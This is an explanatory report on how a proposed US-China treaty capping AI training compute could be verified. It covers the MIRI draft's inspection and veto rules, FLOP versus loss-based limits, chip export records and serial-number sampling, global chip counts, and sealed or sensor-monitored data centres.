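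The United States is not satisfied and requests a challenge inspection. If the Council approves it at once, inspectors enter the mill by noon on Sunday. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave, including staff. The chemical treaty protects staff from such searches. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

Six days from first letter to entry would be quick by the standards of the chemical treaty, but a hidden cluster of 2,000 H100s or more could complete a forbidden run before inspectors arrived. At 50 percent utilisation in FP8, 2,000 H100s need about 5.8 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors might still find the chips, which are harder to remove than a model file.

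All this assumes that China, as a Council member, votes for its own inspection. If it votes no, there is no inspection, and China has not violated its duty to admit inspectors, because that duty begins only when the Council calls for an inspection. A formal finding of violation also needs China's vote, as do orders to surrender chips or accept more monitoring. The United States could impose trade restrictions, freeze assets or deny visas on its own. It could also go to the UN Security Council, but China has a veto there too.

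The remaining power is protective action, which any member may take on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the draft's limits. Such actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. The draft calls them a last resort and requires them to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly name its targets and state the conditions under which it will stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The Council reviews the attack, but the United States could block a finding against itself just as China blocked the inspection.

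The draft could allow a strike on little evidence, because it presumes that any unauthorised training beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. If the chips in the mill ran for 12 days, they would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Under the draft, such a run could give the United States a legal ground for a strike, limited only by the requirement of proportionality.

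### What independent verification can replace

In addition to relying on the Council, the draft has the United States and China each run independent verification efforts, based on their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues expect that each country would insist on reaching its own conclusions. States may not interfere with one another's satellites and other national technical means, or hide activities from them. The technical body passes everything it learns to both governments.

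These efforts would work best against large sites. The paper rates satellites and aircraft as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use at 100. Measuring electricity use from outside helps only at 10,000 and above. The invented mill has 2,000 chips, so American analysts might suspect it was a data center but could not be sure.

Intelligence gathered without inspections can also be wrong, as the CIA was about Iraq's weapons in 2002. A Council veto on inspections would leave the United States relying on this kind of intelligence, and the treaty would let it use force on that basis.

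Sharing everything with both governments would probably also lead Washington to keep its best evidence to itself. If it gave the technical body satellite images of the mill, the body would have to pass them to Beijing, which could then work out what American satellites can see. The draft's notes say that the technical body must keep intelligence secret, but the treaty text forbids it to withhold information from either country. UNMOVIC avoided this problem by accepting intelligence from governments without passing any on.

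A different voting rule would remove the veto. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it. With only two members, the equivalent rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both object. Each could then inspect the other over its objection, and the cap of 20 a year would limit abuse. Both governments would probably resist this rule, because neither wants foreign inspectors in a military building whenever its rival asks.

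### An agency in place of the coalition

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case for a ban, has another version of the text. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers say they are not well versed in international law, most limits and deadlines are the same, but an international agency does the work:

| | November 2025 draft | Book version |
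|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China, with others by agreement | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Challenge inspection | Both members must agree | 8 of 15 votes |
| Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time |
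| Reports on declared runs | Go to the United States and China | Stay with the agency unless it finds a violation |
| Amendments | The Council decides | Any member state can block |

In the textile mill case, China could no longer stop the inspection alone. It would need seven other Council members to vote against the inspection or abstain. China could still refuse to let inspectors in, as North Korea did in 1993, but that would clearly violate a decision by a body that neither side controls. Other governments would find it easier to support sanctions after such a violation than after a disputed American intelligence report.

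The agency and the coalition share a weakness. Both versions let the inspected state approve the inspection team's members, according to the book version's *Article X*, and neither covers what happens if the state rejects every name. Both sides would need to agree on a long list of acceptable inspectors before any dispute arose.

The coalition may be more likely to form, because the United States and China have most of the chips and companies that the treaty would restrict, and they would otherwise have to accept being outvoted by countries with almost nothing at stake. Scher and colleagues also argue that a small Council can change the rules faster. Such an agreement could start with two members and bar each from vetoing inspections on its own soil, which would keep rule changes fast and avoid deadlock.

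Law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their scope is broader than the MIRI draft's in one respect, since the draft largely permits the use of existing models and concentrates on training new ones. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

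If they are right about the incentives, an innocent government has good reason to admit inspectors, because refusing could drive its rival back into the race. But it might still refuse in order to protect military secrets, and its rival could not tell whether the refusal hid a violation. So even two governments that both prefer restraint would need an inspection rule that does not depend on the accused state's consent at the time.

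### Sovereignty, secrets and force

Most countries would have little say under the November draft, and this would be the hardest part for them to accept. They could attend Council meetings by invitation but would have no vote, and the Council could amend the treaty without their consent. To leave, a state must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months for the NPT, and must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. In return, members may own and buy AI chips, which the draft would normally deny to non-members. That is a strong incentive to join, though governments might see it as a threat.

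Each state would gain the power to register computers and examine training code and data within its borders. MIRI's text concedes that a government could abuse this power, but argues that a race to superintelligence could leave far greater power with a handful of people, and that narrow mandates and international control would reduce the risk of abuse. How convincing this is depends largely on how likely one thinks superintelligence is.

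Companies would object too. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, one of the draft's authors, contrasts AI with the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments phased out. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. The first figure measures annual sales and the second the value of a company, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but Scher is surely right that the AI industry has more to lose.

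Disputes over commercial secrets are one reason the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and an inspector who checks it may see valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. The article places large AI clusters between such cases and technologies that are easier to inspect. Thousands of chips are easy to recognise, but a competitor would most like to see the code and data on them.

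The MIRI draft protects models unevenly. Inspectors may not carry data out of a facility, but the technical body can request the finished model. Under one article, no state gains access to models it did not train unless the owner agrees. Another requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. If the second article prevailed, a rival government could legally obtain a company's model, its most valuable file. To prevent this, negotiators would have to state that models are exempt from the sharing requirement.

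The register would also serve as a list of targets, as Iran feared its own declarations would. This is partly intentional. MIRI wants chips in fewer places so that other states can more easily watch them and, if necessary, disable them, and it expects this threat to deter cheating. But a government that expects an attack might hide or disperse its chips, which would make the inspectors' work harder.

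The most serious objection is to the use of force. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. MIRI relies on a broader claim, that the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting first. States that sign the treaty could accept this claim among themselves, but non-members would not have agreed to it, and Charter obligations take precedence over those in other treaties.

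MIRI's 2025 text cites as precedents the computer sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. It notes that precedents show only that states can take such actions, not that the actions work. In both Iran and Iraq, bombing interrupted inspections for a long time. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, which would be the main suspects under an AI treaty, both have them.

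MIRI replies that states would consider such attacks with or without a treaty, and that open rules at least make the threat clear and limit its use. That is fair about attacks in general, but it doesn't require a promise not to retaliate, which a nuclear-armed government would be unlikely to keep if attacked.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole text at once and describes a gradual path. The United States and China would first track their own chips, then set up secure channels between officials and announce large training runs to each other, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, but neither government has offered to announce its training runs.

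### Whether FLOP limits still track the danger

The authors would have preferred to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so the draft limits FLOP, which is only one ingredient of them. The limit of 10^24 is slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The authors did not expect models below the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved.

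That margin is small. The text cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and after two years it could match a model that originally needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The same trend would eventually bring much larger models within the limit. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train with today's algorithms, 100 times what the draft permits. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, developers could train that model within the limit after about 4.2 years, or after about 2.6 years if it falls to a sixth.

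The draft tries to slow this progress by restricting research on algorithms. It also lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. But a lower limit is harder to enforce. Under the current limit, 16 unmonitored H100s would need two years to reach the forbidden level. If the limit fell to 10^23, the same chips would need 73 days. To restore the two-year margin, the treaty would have to cover any cluster above 1.6 H100-equivalents. MIRI puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a cluster of 5 to 16 ordinary machines could require registration.

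One alternative is to measure the model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that really comes next. With N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens.

If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss would be ln 8, or about 2.08. At one in four, it would be 1.39. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough.

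A better algorithm lowers loss even when the computation stays the same, so loss captures progress that a FLOP count misses. But it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code or solve scientific problems. The MIRI draft's FLOP count includes that stage. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the American AI company where Kaplan is chief science officer. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but writes that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system would have to offset. Measuring loss would also be difficult for inspectors, who would need access to the model and a test text that the developer had never seen, since a model trained on the test would score too well.

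Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest capping the total computing power a company uses to improve AI, instead of limiting each run. The cap would cover the many experiments that lead to better algorithms, and companies would gain nothing by splitting a run into pieces. But inspectors would have to decide whether a job served safety research, a product or a stronger model. Westover and Sheffield prefer to count doubtful cases towards the cap, and would drop some of the exceptions if they proved too hard to judge.

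Limits on training do not control how people use existing models. The MIRI draft allows this use to continue because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. MIRI warned that if a model with that ability appeared, inspectors would have to monitor its use too. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, and proposes to publish how much of its research they do. A treaty signed today would therefore need the rules on running models that the 2025 draft left for later.

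Most of these newer measures depend on data from the developer's systems. A FLOP limit is cruder, but inspectors can partly check compliance without that data, because chip makers and sellers know how many chips they delivered.

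## AI chip export checks: purchase records and serial numbers

US export enforcement is the closest existing equivalent to a treaty check on chip deliveries. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tries to establish whether chips sold to other countries stay with the declared buyer. Although BIS enforces US law rather than a treaty, a treaty inspectorate would work from the same invoices, shipping papers and serial numbers.

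### One chip's paper trail

Take an Nvidia chip that a Californian company builds into a server for a data center in Malaysia. At each stage someone creates a record, mostly for ordinary business reasons:

| Stage | Typical documents | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Production records, quarterly reports to BIS on certain chip designers | How many chips the factory made, and for whom |
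| Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory | Assembly and test records | How many finished chips worked |
| Server maker | Purchase order, commercial invoice, parts list | Who bought the chips and which server holds them |
| Export | Licence, electronic export filing, air waybill or bill of lading | Quantity, route and declared recipient |
| Distributor and reseller | Resale invoice, delivery note, end-use statement | Who bought the server next, and for what purpose |
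| Data center | Receiving report, inventory log | What arrived and where it stands |

The export filing is especially useful because the exporter must submit it before the goods leave, and BIS can read it. An inspector can compare it with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report. But a server assembled in Taiwan can go to Malaysia without passing through American customs, in which case there may be no filing.

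Purchase records are hardest to follow among resellers. Three large distributors dominate the trade, but they sell to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips, although they may not ignore warning signs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore proposes using document checks mainly on direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. It rates the method's effectiveness as low, because a moderately resourced smuggler can forge papers or hide behind a shell company. UN inspectors in Iraq had the same trouble with brokers and false certificates.

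### What the Commerce Department can demand

Within the United States, BIS has strong powers over documents. Exporters must keep records for five years, and BIS can review licences, invoices and shipping papers, though Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically it does so.

A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets exporters apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, as long as those shipments do not exceed half of what the exporter ships to American users. An independent American laboratory must test each batch before export, though it may test only a representative sample of its choosing. The test confirms the chips' performance but cannot show where they go afterwards.

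On November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in the wider restrictions it had filed shortly before the Shenzhen summit. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Exporters, chip factories and data centers abroad must also investigate who owns their customers.

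The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. One H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 50 percent utilisation in FP8, these could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

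BIS officers have no general right to enter a building abroad. They visit buyers with the host government's consent, and their leverage is mainly commercial. BIS can refuse further licences, fine a foreign reseller or put a company it could not verify on a public warning list. Having someone arrested abroad requires the Justice Department and a government willing to extradite. An AI inspectorate would have no chip supply of its own to cut off, so the treaty would have to give it the right to enter.

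In 2024 BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and they had to check machine tools, aircraft parts and other controlled goods as well as chips. If twelve officers each inspected one data center a week and did nothing else, they could make about 600 visits a year. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect even this to close the gap in resources.

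### The proposed site inspection

In their September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald set out a four-step inspection that BIS or a private auditor could carry out. Using auditors would reduce the work for BIS staff, but BIS would first have to create a system for accrediting them.

The company first sends its export licence, end-use statement, delivery logs, a plan of the server racks and a list of serial numbers. It also names the people who will meet the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the figures reported to BIS, read the serial numbers of a random sample and look through the company's equipment database. They then take photographs stamped with the time and location and save screenshots of the matching inventory records. In their report, they list the chips they verified, any discrepancies, and the company's explanations or proposed corrections, and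 state whether BIS should investigate further.

Inspectors need a reliable list of chips to check the racks against, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often lacks one. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, which may differ from what it holds today. The general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), however, requires approved foreign data centers to keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year.

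A 2026 indictment shows how a company might deceive inspectors. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment that had already left. Prosecutors also say one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection.

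Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identities of everyone they meet, look for tampered stickers and make sure the machines work. The strongest test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using the secret cryptographic key stored inside it. This takes longer, so they would use serial numbers for a first check and the key for confirmation.

Another proposal is a live video tour in which an auditor directs an employee with a camera. This would cost less than a visit, but the operator could stage the scene or replace the video with AI-generated footage. The auditor would make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

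### How many chips to check

Reading every serial number at a site with 100,000 chips would take far too long, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a large theft. Suppose 1 percent of the listed chips are missing. Each chip the inspectors pick has a 99 percent chance of being there, so the chance of finding all of 300 in place is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Therefore

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

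The required sample size is nearly the same for 10,000 chips as for 100,000 if the same share is missing. But 1 percent of the chips at a very large site is a lot of computing power. The table assumes 100,000 listed H100s, with the missing ones running at 50 percent utilisation in FP8.

| Missing chips | Share of the list | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time the missing chips need for 10^24 FLOP |
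|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 59 | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 4 months |
| 16 | 0.016% | about 17,000 | 2 years |

Sampling lets inspectors detect large-scale diversion with little effort, but it is unlikely to reveal that an operator has removed two servers from a huge site.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every dummy. If half of the dummies passed as real, the chance of finding a gap with 300 checks would fall from 95 to 78 percent, and if all of them passed, it would fall to zero.

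Operators who follow the rules will also have missing serial numbers, because they replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. If inspectors checked 300 serial numbers from a year-old list at a site with that replacement rate, they would find at least one mismatch 74 percent of the time, or about half the time with a six-month-old list. A missing serial number is therefore weak evidence of a violation unless the operator has to record every replacement promptly.

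Instead of visiting, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to cause little disruption because data centers swap faulty chips anyway, but a full sample would be much larger than those routine swaps. At the same fault rate, a site with 30,000 chips would replace about 135 a year, and a single request for 300 would be more than twice that number.

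### A tracking law still before Congress

Random checks are of little use if the operator has time to bring the chips back before inspectors arrive. The main chip-tracking bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would not necessarily prevent this. The bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of verifying whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The department could choose site audits, company attestations or location signals from the chips.

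The committee's text refers to "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic visits need not be random or unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. The Commerce Department could still write short-notice visits into its own rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

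Supporters have tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. China denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The defence bill put forward in December includes language from the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions amid Nvidia probe* (2026), but it had not become law as of December 9.

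### Twenty million chips

Before inspectors can sample a site, they have to know that it exists. The research group Epoch AI has used company documents, building permits and satellite images to work out who owns the world's AI chips and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, summarise the results:

| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide total | 20.2 million | 100% |
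| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, but not to a company | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has located | about 3 million | 15% |

Many more chips can be traced to an owner than to a location, partly because a company's purchase records do not show which building the chips went to. Epoch AI also looked only for large facilities, using public sources. Inspectors who could demand delivery addresses should locate much more than 15 percent.

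Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, since a million H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes and 10^26 in 28 hours.

### Why small hidden sites are the hardest problem

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: controlling chips at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to such sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They ask what happens to each task as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a violation.

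The first two tasks become more expensive but remain possible, in their view. Inspectors watch monitored chips individually, however few a violation requires, and the MIRI draft's last resorts, switching off chips and closing factories, remain available. Finding hidden chips has no such fallback, because inspectors cannot switch off a site they do not know about. Small sites also look increasingly like ordinary buildings:

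| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Known data centers above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units, unusual for such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those of hospitals and supermarkets | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

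At 600 visits a year, BIS's officers would need 17 to 50 years to visit every data center in the last row once. A hidden cluster of that size could also be outside a known data center, since millions of other commercial buildings use as much electricity.

The evidence for a sharp change at about 10 megawatts is thin and comes largely from one program that looks for data centers in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above that level and missed every site below it, but only four sites were below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also warn that a government that made a serious effort might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

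Their confidence in the second task seems too high. They assume a working system that tracks every new chip to a monitored site, which would let inspectors search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. But the alleged Super Micro scheme involved a well-known manufacturer and chips that were already under export control. If chips can be diverted on the way to the buyer, the hidden stock can keep growing and inspectors would have to keep searching.

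### A worldwide balance

Inspectors could catch some of these leaks by adding up the records of all countries, as the IAEA does with the nuclear material in a single plant:

Chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in transit or storage − chips certified as destroyed

Even if a smuggled chip appears in no import record, it will still be missing from the count somewhere else. The count would have to include chips that China makes for itself, which American export records do not cover.

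If the two sides of the balance agreed and random checks confirmed the site lists, inspectors would have good evidence that declared purchases and stocks match. They still could not rule out other stocks. With 20.2 million chips, a 1 percent error is 202,000 chips, and the balance would also miss chips from an undeclared factory or chips replaced with dummies.

Even if every chip were accounted for, inspectors would know only how many chips there were and where. An operator could have all 100,000 of its chips in the right racks, with the correct serial numbers, and still have used them for a forbidden training run.

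## Proposed designs for sealed and monitored data centers

After counting every chip at a site, inspectors still need to find out what the chips do between visits. At 50 percent utilisation in FP8, 1,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so an operator could complete two runs of this size between monthly inspections. More frequent visits would help little, because inspectors cannot see what a chip is computing.

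Inspectors could close this gap by sealing the chips so that nobody can use them unnoticed, or by letting the chips run and monitoring the work they do. Researchers have proposed designs for both, but nobody has yet done either under a treaty, and much of the equipment still has to be built or tested.

### What a seal on AI hardware would show

Chips that are supposed to stay off are the easiest to check. The operator cuts the power, and inspectors seal the switch and cabinet doors and meter the supply line. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator with all its chips in one facility can cut their power from a single point. The MIRI draft would require this whenever other checks leave doubts.

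If an operator switched 1,000 sealed H100s back on and an electronic seal reported it within six hours, the chips would by then have performed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2 percent of the 10^24 limit. Under the MIRI draft's timetable, inspectors could enter the site six days after the first complaint, when a run to that limit would be about half finished. With metal seals and monthly visits, inspectors might not learn of the run until it had ended.

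However, a shutdown is expensive. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, leaving 1,000 H100s idle loses $60,000 a day in rental income, so governments and companies will want to keep permitted work going.

Chips also leave their racks for repair or resale, or because a treaty requires their owner to move them to a monitored site. Inspectors would check the serial numbers and seal the crate, and colleagues at the destination would examine the seal before anyone unpacked the crate. An intact seal shows that nobody opened the crate on the way, but the chips could have been altered before they were packed. If one government tested them in its own laboratory, the other might suspect it of altering them. Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore propose, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a joint facility where engineers from both sides examine the same equipment at the same time.

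For chips doing permitted work, Harack and colleagues suggest enclosing a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work closely together, and routing its cables through a monitored gateway. The enclosure would be tamper-evident, meaning that forcing it open would leave signs for inspectors to find. It would protect the wiring and the monitoring equipment, but it could not prevent the operator from running a forbidden program on a machine that has not been tampered with.

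| Situation | What intact seals show | What they cannot show | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Nobody has restored the power or opened the cabinets | Whether the operator has other chips elsewhere | Can wait for the next visit |
| Moving between sites | Nobody has opened the crate since inspectors closed it | Whether someone altered the chips beforehand | Faulty chips and their replacements travel under seal too |
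| Running permitted work | Nobody has opened the enclosure or changed its cables | What the chips are computing | An inspector attends, or the chip stays off until the next visit |

Repairs would take up the most inspector time at working sites. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or roughly one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have 48 a day, though not all of them would require someone to open a cabinet. The American supercomputing center that replaced 0.45 percent of its chips a year would replace only slightly more than one a day if it had 100,000 chips.

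If the operator left dead chips in place until a weekly visit, about nine would build up between visits, which hardly matters among 100,000. But a broken switch or cooling pump that stops a whole pod must be fixed sooner, so a large site would probably need inspectors living nearby. Harack and colleagues propose that an inspector watch each repair, but say that researchers still need to study how much this would slow the work.

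For military users, who may refuse to reveal where their computers are, Harack and colleagues sketch a data center in a shipping container, an idea they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect the container at the joint facility, and the owner could then take it to a secret location. Equipment inside would keep sending signed reports that the container was intact. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection. This design could narrow the MIRI draft's exception for national security sites, but the owner would also have to bring the container back for most repairs, and its signals might reveal its location.

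### Checking a data center while it works

Suppose a company declares that it uses the 10,000 H100s in one hall only to answer users' questions. A full check would begin with an inventory. Inspectors compare the chips with the register and walk through the building with its plans, looking for rooms or cables that the company left out. They do not need to open any files for this step, so staff can lock every screen during the walk-through.

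They then seal the cabinets and install cameras that cover doors, cabinets and cable ducts but no screens. The recordings would show whether someone opened a cabinet but would reveal nothing about the model inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, as the IAEA does, so the company would not have to send live pictures of its building abroad.

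Next, technicians put taps on the network cables to copy the traffic passing through them. On a fibre-optic cable, a tap can be a passive splitter, which sends part of the light down a second fibre and contains no reprogrammable computer. Taps on every cable to the outside create what Harack and colleagues call a digital perimeter, which data cannot cross unnoticed. Taps between the chips would reveal more about the work, but Harack and colleagues consider it impractical to record all of that traffic because there is so much of it. Baker and colleagues would record a random sample. They warn that tapping every connection between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware to accommodate the taps.

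If inspectors kept the copied traffic, they would have the customers' conversations and perhaps the model itself, so equipment at the site immediately converts the traffic to cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, typically 256 bits long. The same data always give the same number, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to recover the data from the number. Inspectors take the hashes and leave the traffic with the company. If the company later alters a record, it will no longer match its hash.

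Someone could identify a very short message by computing the fingerprint of every likely word and comparing each with the message's fingerprint. To guard against this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) recommends that each fingerprint cover at least ten tokens, or many messages together.

Inspectors occasionally pick fingerprints at random and challenge the company to produce the traffic behind them. Because the company cannot predict which ones they will pick, it has to keep accurate records of everything, but it reveals only a tiny part of them. The arithmetic is the same as for random checks of serial numbers. With 3,200 challenges, inspectors have a 96 percent chance of catching a company that falsified one record in a thousand, however much traffic the site produces.

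The company sends the challenged records, the model and the code to a separate facility that both sides trust. Computers there run the same model on the same questions and check whether the answers produce the same fingerprint. To check declared training, they repeat a section of it between two checkpoints. Only a short result, such as pass or fail, leaves the building, and the facility then erases the company's files.

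Dividing control of this facility can build trust in it. Baker and colleagues would let the inspectors supply and operate the computers, while the inspected side controls the surrounding rooms and every connection to the outside. Harack and colleagues would put the facility in a neutral country, or build several so that each could be checked against the others. The facility could be fairly small, since rerunning 1 percent of a 12-day training run on 1,000 H100s takes about 2,800 chip-hours, or less than two days on 64 H100s.

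Choosing the chips is harder. To repeat the work exactly, the facility needs the same type of chip the operator used, and one of the governments may not trust its manufacturer. The inspectors could imitate the chip in software instead, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Reruns can confirm the work a company declares. They cannot rule out that some of its chips did something else and produced no declared results at all. For that, inspectors need another balance:

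Unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours for confirmed work − confirmed idle time

Over 30 days, the hall with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 percent of the total. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would take 0.4 percent. If inspectors there could measure the work to within 2 percent, five such runs could fit undetected within the error.

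Baker and colleagues acknowledge that measurements from outside the chip are imprecise, and recommend relying on these measurements where a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm. Their design covers only workloads that use thousands of chips for several months. Running 3,000 H100s for three months at 50 percent utilisation in FP8 performs about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 23 times the MIRI draft's limit. The methods may therefore work as intended and still miss the run on 1,000 chips.

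### What sensors can recognise

Inspectors could check that chips are idle or answering questions by measuring how much electricity the chips draw. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even detailed power data did not reliably show what kind of work a data center was doing, whether or not the operator tried to disguise it. Experiments in 2026 gave much better results, at least on individual chips.

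Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. A program learned the patterns of permitted work (answering questions and idling) and raised an alarm at anything else. Although it was given no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

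In two other experiments from the same year, programs learned from labelled examples to distinguish AI training from other work. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp recognised training from a chip's current with 97 percent accuracy, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent using readings from inside nine types of chip. Both programs did worse against some kinds of disguise that were not in their examples, and in one case detection fell to 43 percent. Teaching a program to recognise the permitted work instead seems better for a treaty, because inspectors cannot collect examples of every disguise.

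This approach depends on honest recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found that the monitor could miss training if these recordings were incomplete or the operator had corrupted them. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and test the monitor regularly by running known training jobs, although such a test does not reveal every fault.

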